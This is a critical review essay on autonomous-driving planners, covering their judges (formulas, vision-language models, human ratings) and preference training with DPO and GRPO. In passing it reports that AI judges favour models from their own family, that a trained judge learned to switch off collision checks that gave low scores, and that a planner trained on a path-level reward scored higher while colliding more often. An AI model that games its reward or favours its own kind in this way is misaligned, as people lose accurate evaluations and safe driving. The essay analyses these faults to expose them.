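None of the seven checks covers traffic lights, although running a red light is one of the paper's examples of unreasonable driving. A car that runs a red light smoothly and without a near miss can get full marks whichever checks the model selects.

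### The 862 pairs

For its second test, *DriveJudge* used DriveCritic's pairs after removing 304 that the researchers considered ambiguous. The recorded-path rule's figure on the full set is derived from the author's labels, and the other figures are published results.

| Judge | All 1,166 pairs | Filtered 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always the recorded path (equivalent to ADE) | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
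| GPT-5, no extra training | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Trained image classifier | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | – | 80.6% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | – | 82.8% |

GPT-5 and the image classifier each have the same score in both columns. That is unlikely to happen by chance when a quarter of the pairs have been removed, so the second paper probably copied these scores from the first.

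The filter appears to have been one-sided. The recorded path wins 608 (70.5%) of the 862 remaining pairs. It had won 912 before the filter, so it had won all 304 of the removed pairs. In the original test, the recorded path won exactly 304 progress-only pairs and 608 lane-keeping pairs. The simplest explanation is that the filter removed every progress-only pair in which the author preferred the slower path and kept every pair in which the author preferred the faster one.

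The EPDMS results fit this explanation. The formula was right on about 483 pairs before filtering and 487 afterwards, so nearly all of its 15-point gain came from dropping pairs it got wrong. The published totals can't prove which pairs the researchers removed, though a list of those pairs would. But a filter that removed only ambiguous pairs should also have discarded some that the faster path had won.

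This matters for DriveJudge because it can never prefer the slower of two paths that differ only in progress and are subject to the same checks. The faster path wins if the progress check is on, and the paths tie if it is off. DriveJudge got about 714 of the pairs left after filtering right, so if it failed on all the removed ones, its accuracy on the full set would be 61%, well below DriveCritic's 76%. Its reported lead of 6.5 points holds only for the pairs left after filtering.

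### What a judge inherits from its teacher

Trained only on the annotators' verdicts, the smaller DriveJudge model matched 58.8% of the pair labels, hardly more than EPDMS. Reinforcement learning on DriveCritic's training pairs raised this to 80.6%. Most of the improvement on pairs therefore came from labels based on the recorded-path assumption and GPT-5's choices, not from the large set of human annotations.

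If GPT-5 rates a car that hangs back at a junction more favourably than most people do, a judge trained on its choices will probably do the same. Researchers could check for this by asking several people about the pairs on which GPT-5 and the main author disagreed, then comparing the trained judge's choices with theirs and GPT-5's.

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a judge without human labels. NAVSIM's formula supplied the labels for collisions, drivable area and progress, and a larger model, Qwen3.5, labelled whether each path ran a red light or crossed a solid line. The 1-billion-parameter judge matched 97.6% of these legality labels. That figure measures agreement with Qwen3.5, so the judge would count as correct if it repeated a Qwen3.5 mistake, such as taking a broken line for a solid one.

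*AgentLens* (2026), a study of AI systems that write software, gives an idea of how strongly models can favour their own family. It had GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 judge the same contests between agents built on those two models. The judges disagreed on 23% of the comparisons, with each favouring the agent from its own family in 18% and the other's in 5%. A judge taught by GPT-5 could similarly favour a planner trained on GPT-5's choices.

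### The order of presentation

A judge that compares two paths may favour whichever comes first. Song and colleagues tested for this by swapping the order of the paths in every test pair. Their judge chose the same path in both orders in 81.8% of the pairs, up from 74.9% for the untrained model.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this inconsistency, because it was about 76% in both orders. When the judge's answer changes with the order, exactly one of the two answers is right, so the gains and losses from swapping the order nearly cancel. The published figures together imply that the judge was right in both orders on only about 67% of the pairs.

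The order of the options can sway AI judges in other fields far more. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a study of video editing, a Gemini model preferred the human's edit 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Repeated runs in the same order gave consistent answers, so they would not have revealed this bias. *TASTE* (2026), which compares AI judges with professional designers, found that the position of the images determined the verdict of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in 68% of pairs.

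A simple remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and discard the pairs on which its choice of path changes, though this doubles the number of queries. DriveJudge largely avoids the problem by scoring each path separately.

### Evidence from other scenes

Every pair in these tests comes from NAVSIM and consists of a recorded path and one from the library. DriveJudge's two-second windows come from a different collection of recordings, but they contain only human driving. So neither test measures how well a judge recognises planners' mistakes.

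*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model as a judge against expert ratings of Waymo's difficult scenes. A planner proposed 12 paths per scene, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one after describing the scene, the important objects and the risks. Its choices averaged 7.30 on the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), compared with 7.23 for the path to which the planner assigned the highest probability. Choosing at random would give 7.08, the average over all 12 paths.

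The researchers describe the model's choices as a high-quality proxy for human preference, but a gain of 0.07 on a ten-point scale is weak evidence for this. They attribute the small gain to the tolerances around the rated paths. The distance to the top-rated path showed a larger improvement, falling from 3.19 to 2.95 metres. Both measures are indirect, because no person rated the 12 paths. A direct test would be to have raters choose from the same 12 and count how often their choices match the model's.

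### The case for formulas

A formula always gives the same path in the same scene the same score, regardless of the order or wording of the question. It also measures distances better than an untrained model can judge them from an image. When Chen and colleagues asked six untrained vision-language models about collisions, the models matched the formula's labels 30% to 64% of the time. Their own trained judge reached 81%. When it chose among four paths from a planner, it raised the average PDMS only from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best path would have given 93.0.

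A contextual judge may not change the ranking of whole planners much either. *DriveJudge* scored eight planners on NAVSIM's test scenes and ranked them in the same order as EPDMS, except that two adjacent planners swapped places. All eight scored about 0.06 higher than under EPDMS. The paper takes this as a sign that planners are better than the formula suggests, but the judge had learned to switch off checks that gave low scores, so higher totals were likely even if the planners were no better.

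Anyone can read a formula and work out what it misses, such as driving direction in PDMS. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this gap using 42 pairs of paths that matched on the scored terms. One path in each pair went the wrong way along a lane, for an average of 8.8 metres. The average difference in PDMS was about 0.00002.

They also found that paths failed the comfort check in only 0.14% of their evaluations, so the check hardly distinguishes one path from another. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of one planner's candidate paths tied for the best PDMS even though some wobbled more than others. These are serious faults, but engineers can trace each one to a term in the formula and change it. Finding a comparable fault in a vision-language model takes many test scenes, and retraining the model to remove it may create another.

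A formula also applies its collision penalty regardless of any argument against it. EPDMS has one narrow exception because, according to the formula in *PriorEye* (2026), its waiver also covers collisions. This should rarely matter, since the recorded drivers averaged 1.00 on the collision term.

DriveJudge's exception is wider. Its instructions require the model to always treat collision checks as critical, but the scoring formula removes the penalty if the model marks them as questionable. The training labels can encourage this. If annotators approved of a window in which faulty object data made the car appear to hit something, the model learned to ignore the collision check in similar scenes. Keeping the two collision checks always on would prevent this, and the model could still decide when a solid line or the centre of the lane matters.

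## Training driving models on preferences

Engineers can use a judge's comparisons or scores of candidate paths to change how a planner drives. The training works the same way whether the judge is a person, a formula or another model, so a planner "trained on preferences" may never have learned from human judgement. Many recent studies use either direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the planner on stored preference pairs, or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains it on rewards for paths it has just proposed.

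### Direct preference optimization

In the RLHF loop, the planner maximizes its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original planner, known as the reference. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal planner gives each path x the probability

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the two planners' probabilities:

r(x) = β ln [π(x) / π_ref(x)] + constant

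A path's score therefore depends on how much more likely training has made it. The constant is the same for every path in a scene, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. This means that engineers can skip the reward model and train the planner on the pairs directly, by reducing

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(better) / π_ref(better)] − β ln [π(worse) / π_ref(worse)])

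where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Cai and colleagues' loss for takeovers has the same form without the reference.

In the van example, suppose the reference planner has a 60% chance of waiting (path A), a 20% chance of crossing the line (path B) and a 20% chance of doing something else. A person prefers B. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training brings A and B to 40% each, B's probability has doubled and A's has fallen by a third. With β = 1, the score gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which implies a 75% chance that a person prefers B, and the loss is 0.29. With β = 0.1, the same shift would imply only a 53% chance, and training would keep moving the planner further from the reference.

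The loss depends only on the two paths in the pair, so training could also reach a loss of 0.29 by cutting A from 60% to 10% and B from 20% to 10%. The remaining 80% would then go to manoeuvres that nobody compared, such as squeezing past the van.

### Group relative policy optimization

GRPO has the planner propose several paths for the same scene and gives each a reward. It then measures how far each reward is from the group's average:

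advantage of path k = (r_k − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes paths with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. Suppose the planner proposes four paths with these rewards:

| Path | Reward | Difference from the mean of 7 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +2 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 8 | +1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
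| 4 | 4 | −3 | −1.60 |

Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward in each scene. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. In *AutoVLA*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) also argue that comparison within a group suits driving because a scene often allows several feasible paths.

The advantage is relative, so the least bad of four dangerous paths becomes more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 8.02, 8.01, 8.00 and 7.97 would give the same advantages as those in the table, even though nobody could tell such paths apart. If all the rewards are equal, the planner learns nothing from the scene. With the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) as the reward, this happens whenever every proposed path gets the floor score of 4, which is when the planner is furthest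 from what raters wanted.

DPO needs only labelled pairs, which people can supply in advance, but GRPO needs a reward for every new path the planner proposes. People can't watch all of these paths, so even when the labels come from people, a formula or a reward model has to extend them to the new paths.

### Aggressive driving at Li Auto

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) present TrajHF, a method from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and its academic partners, in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An earlier project, in 2023, used RLHF to make simulated traffic more realistic, and another in 2024 applied it to lane changes, with a reward model fitted to preference pairs of short driving segments.

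TrajHF has no such pairs. The team first tried to label driving styles by hand, but found this inefficient. Instead, they used takeovers to find the kinds of scene in which driving style matters. These takeovers fall into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". The team then used rules to pick out the moments when speed or direction changed, and staff checked a random sample. The resulting dataset contains 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving, including 3,835 for training.

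For each scene, the planner proposes eight paths, and GRPO rewards each one for being close to the path the human drove. Half the reward depends on the average distance between the two paths and half on the distance between their end points. Another term keeps the planner close to its original behaviour. The "human feedback" is therefore a set of recorded paths with a style label, and nobody compared two candidate paths to produce it.

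Li and colleagues compared GRPO with the untrained planner and with one that only copied the aggressive drivers. In the table, lower errors are better.

| Measure | Before | Copying | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scenes: average error of the proposed paths | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Aggressive scenes: error of the closest path | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Aggressive scenes: diversity of the paths | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
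| Ordinary scenes: average error of the proposed paths | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary scenes: error of the closest path | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Style at least as good as before, according to evaluators | – | 65% | 75% |

GRPO lowered the average error in both kinds of scene, but part of this reduction may come from lower diversity. If paths are scattered around the right one, bunching them together reduces the average error even when their centre doesn't move. But the closest path ended up further from what the driver did. This matters when the right response is unusual, because a planner with less varied proposals is less likely to include it.

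The last row comes from five professional annotators, who compared paths in 199 scenes without knowing which planner had produced them. This is a strength, since few studies ask people about the new paths a trained planner proposes. But the annotators were asked which path better matched the aggressive style, so their answers don't show that anyone would prefer to ride in the car. The researchers also hand-picked the scenes where the original planner's paths least matched that style.

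The 75% is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes ties. It would have been the same if annotators had called half the comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly. The original planner won outright in about a quarter of the judgements against GRPO, compared with about a third against copying.

Efficiency probably improved, since the examples show the trained planner overtaking where the original stayed behind. In one, it moves into the opposite lane to pass vulnerable road users while another vehicle is oncoming. Li and colleagues describe this as more aggressive and efficient, but they give no collision or time-to-collision figures for the Li Auto scenes, so the effect on safety is unknown. They also found that distance from the human path was a poor measure of whether a planner overtakes, although the reward they trained on measures that distance.

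The paper presents the method as a way to match diverse driving preferences, but all its preference data favors aggressive driving. Participants in Basu's simulator experiment wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did. A dataset favoring defensive driving would test whether the method can also make a planner more cautious without making it stall.

The paper's best-known result is a PDMS of 93.95 on NAVSIM, compared with 91.3 for the next planner in its table. Human feedback doesn't explain this score, because the experiment tested the underlying planner, for which Li and colleagues describe no preference training. The planner was also tested without Li Auto's pretraining data. It generated 100 candidate paths per scene and a filter chose among them, which probably accounts for some of the lead.

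### Training on Waymo's ratings

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model using ratings that people gave to several paths in the same scene. They started with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it to predict recorded paths from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's difficult scenes. They then trained it with GRPO on the 479 validation scenes with public ratings, using RFS as the main reward and adding a smaller reward for writing the path in the correct format.

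The final run lasted 2,000 steps with 32 samples each, so the program had to calculate at least 64,000 rewards from fewer than 1,500 human ratings. Almost all the feedback the planner received was therefore the RFS formula's estimate of what raters would have thought.

Poutine won Waymo's 2025 competition with an RFS of 7.99. Its score before the GRPO stage, 7.91, would also have won. Training on the ratings thus added about 0.08, not much more than the 0.054 difference between two training runs of the planner NTR that differed only in their random starting values. Other choices had larger effects on the validation scenes, where the planner without GRPO scored 8.12. Leaving out the Japanese driving lowered that score to 7.95, and leaving out the explanations that a larger model had written for the recordings lowered it to 7.94.

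Rowe and colleagues also ran GRPO on 416 of the rated scenes and tested on the other 63. Performance improved in this test too, and a planner whose training included Japanese driving scored higher than one without it. This supports the claim that a few hundred rated scenes can help, although 63 scenes are too few to measure a small gain precisely. RFS gives each path a single total score, so neither test can show whether the planner became safer, more efficient or better at following traffic rules.

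Waymo draws a stronger conclusion from comparing Poutine with AutoVLA, which also trained with GRPO but used average displacement error (ADE) as its reward and scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues say that GRPO helped both planners but helped Poutine much more, and that the reward was the major reason. The two planners also differ in other ways.

| | Poutine | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| RFS on the test scenes | 7.986 | 7.556 |
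| Reward | RFS | ADE |
| Driving data | Waymo and CoVLA (Japan) | Waymo, nuPlan and nuScenes |
| Explanations generated by a larger model | About 240,000 | About 53,000, plus an existing set of questions and answers |
| Camera input | Three cameras, current moment | Three cameras, four successive moments |
| Form of the path | One position per second, joined by a smooth curve | A sequence of short movements from a set of 2,048 |

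Poutine scores 0.43 higher than AutoVLA, but GRPO added only 0.08 to Poutine's score. If GRPO also helped AutoVLA, as Xu and colleagues say, the difference in reward accounts for at most 0.08 of the lead. Poutine already had the other 0.35 or more before it was trained on any ratings.

Scores also vary somewhat between types of scene, which the overall score doesn't show. Zhou and colleagues report on AutoVLA's project page that their planner had the best score on the hand-picked "spotlight" scenes as of 22 May 2025. A fair test of the two rewards would train one copy of a planner with RFS and another with ADE on the same scenes, then ask new raters to compare the two copies' proposed paths.

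### Labels from a formula

DriveDPO, one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' survey, applies DPO to its formula-based pairs. It reached a PDMS of 90.0 in 2025. Scores have risen quickly since, largely because researchers have found more ways to train on the formula.

In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use it to create alternatives to the recorded path. Their planner, DriveSTA, learns from these alternatives in four steps.

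1. Bend and stretch. A program alters the recorded path smoothly to produce at least 3,072 variants per scene, with different speeds and positions.
2. Score. The NAVSIM formula scores each variant against the recorded traffic. About half get full marks and about a third get zero.
3. Select. The program keeps up to 32 paths that score at least 95, pass further safety and comfort checks, and differ from each other by an average of at least 25 centimetres.
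4. Train. The planner learns to propose these paths, while a separate part learns from good and bad variants to predict a path's score.

This produced 2.61 million target paths for 95,998 scenes, with no human judgement beyond the original driving. Rao and colleagues tested the extra targets on a simpler version of the planner that doesn't refine its proposals. With the rest of the training unchanged, these targets raised its PDMS from 93.78 to 94.42. The full planner reached 95.14, compared with 94.85 for ChainFlow-VLA, the planner it builds on.

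| Planner | No collisions | Drivable area | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainFlow-VLA | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 91.9 | 94.85 |
| DriveSTA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 95.14 |

DriveSTA makes more progress and leaves the drivable area less often, but it comes close to a collision slightly more often. PDMS weights progress and time to collision equally, so a gain of 1.0 in progress outweighs a loss of 0.4 in time to collision. A person who put safety first might rank the two planners in the opposite order.

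The target paths favour progress too. In 55% of the scenes with targets, at least one target scored higher than the human driver. When the driver scored below 95, almost all the lost points were for progress, so the formula's "better" path is usually a faster one. People may prefer the slower one. When the annotator for DriveCritic compared paths that differed only in progress, they chose the slower recorded path 60% of the time. If that preference is widespread, many of DriveSTA's targets train the planner to drive faster than people want.

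Rao and colleagues also tested DriveSTA over 345 drives in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator. The main score combines the share of the route completed with the quality of the driving. DriveSTA averaged 44.0, compared with 39.4 for the best competing planner with similar training data. The simpler version of DriveSTA scored 36.9, so the scored alternatives alone don't explain the lead. On the hardest drives, the full version did slightly worse than the simpler one.

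Adding simulated scenes to the training data raised the PDMS to 95.55 but reduced comfort on NAVSIM's second version. The extended comfort score, which measures whether successive plans agree, fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in the rendered continuations of its difficult scenes. PDMS scores each plan separately, so the training did not reward consistency between successive plans.

### Labels from another model

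Gen-Drive, from 2024, was an early planner trained on a model's preferences. Zhou and colleagues group it with TrajHF as work that aligns planners with safety constraints and human driving preferences, but an important difference is that TrajHF's labels come from people's driving rather than from a model.

VL-DPO removes people from the labelling as well. Gemini chooses among the planner's proposed paths, and the planner trains with DPO on pairs based on those choices. The average RFS of Gemini's choices was only 0.07 higher than that of the planner's own first choices, so a planner that learned to reproduce Gemini's choices exactly would gain 0.07 on those scenes. Poutine gained a similar amount, 0.08, from human ratings, but both gains are too small to show which kind of label works better.

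If one of Waymo's raters is too strict about late braking, the error affects that rater's scenes. Gemini can repeat the same error in every scene it labels, and DPO will then treat it as a consistent preference.

### A better score with more collisions

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) at Toyota and the University of North Texas found that a planner can improve on its training score and still drive worse. They adapted a published planner to a new car in a new city, first training it to imitate human driving there. They then used reinforcement learning, with an extended version of NAVSIM's formula as the reward for each proposed path.

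In the closed-loop test, a generative model produced the camera images the planner saw as it drove. The test had 90 four-second events, and the planner replanned about every half second. An event failed if the car caused a collision, left the road, broke a traffic rule or stalled.

| Training | Open-loop score | Success | Collisions | Rule violations | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
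| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then path-level reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then reward from full simulation | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then human-anchored training | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The path-level reward produced the highest open-loop score and the lowest success rate. Most of its open-loop gain over imitation came from comfort, while progress fell slightly. In closed loop, the planner no longer stalled, but it collided almost three times as often as the published planner.

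Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to the start of each plan. The formula scores a whole path of several seconds, but the car follows only the first part before it plans again. That first part was on average 0.64 m/s faster than the car's current speed after imitation, and 0.70 m/s faster after training with the path-level reward. The next plan starts from the higher speed and adds to it. If each of seven plans added 0.70 m/s, the car would end up almost 5 m/s (18 km/h) faster than it started.

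This error barely affects the formula's score. When the researchers made the first part of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster and left the rest unchanged, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. The accumulated speed can't show up in an open-loop test either, because the test resets the car to the recorded speed before every plan.

This explains why the reward failed to correct the planner but doesn't fully explain why the planner got worse. Most of the speed error came from imitation, and the path-level reward added only 0.06 m/s, which seems too little to raise collisions from 7.8% to 12.2%. With 90 events, the increase is about four collisions per run, so chance or some other change in the driving may have contributed.

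### Following the car's own speed

One remedy is to train the planner in a full simulation, where its mistakes affect what happens next. This raised success to 93.0%, but generating the video for one short drive took 17 seconds. Zhu and colleagues developed a faster method, which they call Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning.

1. The planner receives real recorded images and proposes a path.
2. A program moves the car along the first part of that path and calculates its new speed and position.
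3. The planner receives the next recorded images, together with the speed that resulted from its own plan.
4. After several rounds, the formula scores the drive that the car actually carried out.
5. As in GRPO, training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely.

The images no longer match the car's position exactly, but the difference stays small over a few seconds. One such drive takes 0.9 seconds to compute because the program generates no video.

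The reward also includes a comparison with human drivers:

reward = score of the drive × (0.5 + 0.5 × human term)

The human term is 1 if the planned change of speed is within 1 m/s of the range for human drivers in similar conditions, and it falls to zero as the gap grows to 2 m/s. For example, if a drive scores 0.9 but its planned change of speed is 1.5 m/s outside the human range, the human term is 0.5 and the drive receives 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.675. The human term is also zero if the first part of the plan is unsafe.

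With this method, the success rate rose from 82.2% for the published planner to 95.2%, or about 12 more successes in 90 events. The planner's speed error shrank to almost zero (−0.07 m/s). Safety improved, and so did efficiency, at least as measured by stalls. The planner stalled in 1.5% of events, compared with 10.0% for the published planner and none after imitation alone.

The name "human-anchored" overstates the human term's contribution. Scoring the drive that the car carries out, without that term, raised success to 94.4%. Adding the term raised it by another 0.8 percentage points, which is less than one event. The term improved the open-loop score more, from 0.763 to 0.785. It records how people drive rather than how they judge driving, so the experiment doesn't directly test preference labels.

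The drop in success may not be typical. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on NAVSIM with 180 events, the path-level reward raised success from 88.3% to 89.6%. Their own method reached 90.9%, about two more events than the path-level reward. Still, the path-level reward's higher open-loop score did not bring a large improvement in closed-loop driving in either experiment.

All these success rates come from short simulated events that the researchers chose partly because the published planner was likely to fail them. The fixed planner has not yet been shown to drive well for longer than four seconds or on a real road.

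### When the reward is also the test

Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works particularly well when the reward matches the metric used for testing. This is true almost by definition, since training on a metric is the most direct way to raise it. It is harder to establish whether people would notice an improvement.

Testing on new scenes prevents a planner from scoring well by memorizing the training scenes, but it doesn't expose faults in the metric, because training and testing use the same one. RFS, for example, can give the same score to a path that stops short of a pedestrian and to one that hits them. GRPO then gives both paths the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the safe path, and the test score is the same whichever path the planner takes.

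Researchers can also adapt a planner to a test without further training. Rowe and colleagues found that Poutine scored slightly higher when they withheld the command to go left, right or straight, so they left it out of the final system. This is harmless in a competition that scores five seconds of driving, but a car needs directions to take a passenger to their destination.

Rao and colleagues tested each version of their planner on the benchmark at several stages of training and reported the best score. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores makes a planner look better than it is, and they trained each version only once, so the size of the effect is unclear. Part of their 0.29 lead over ChainFlow-VLA could come from this selection. The HUGSIM results are less affected because the researchers chose the planner by its NAVSIM score before testing it on HUGSIM.

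A more convincing experiment would use a different measure at each stage, training on one set of judgements, choosing the final version by a formula, and asking new people to compare its closed-loop driving with the original planner's. Researchers could ask about safety, efficiency and rule adherence separately, since a single total can rise while one of the three gets worse. TrajHF's blind comparison comes closest, although people judged proposed paths instead of closed-loop drives, and only on style.

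### What driving companies report

Waymo describes the most detailed rating programme. Xu and colleagues say that the labellers' reasons for choosing each critical moment provide "valuable feedback for model training and analysis". But they trained their baseline planner only on the public training scenes, which have no ratings. The evidence that ratings improve a planner comes from Poutine, which an academic team built.

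Li Auto has gone further towards training on human feedback. Its evaluators regularly label driving styles as part of their work, which suggests that the company uses such labels beyond this experiment. Li and colleagues call human annotation subjective, inconsistent and costly, and plan to label more data automatically from takeovers. This would give them many more examples, though takeovers are ambiguous.

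Toyota's researchers use recordings of ordinary driving and a formula, with no ratings or comparisons. None of the three companies' papers states that a planner trained on preference labels controls the company's cars on public roads.
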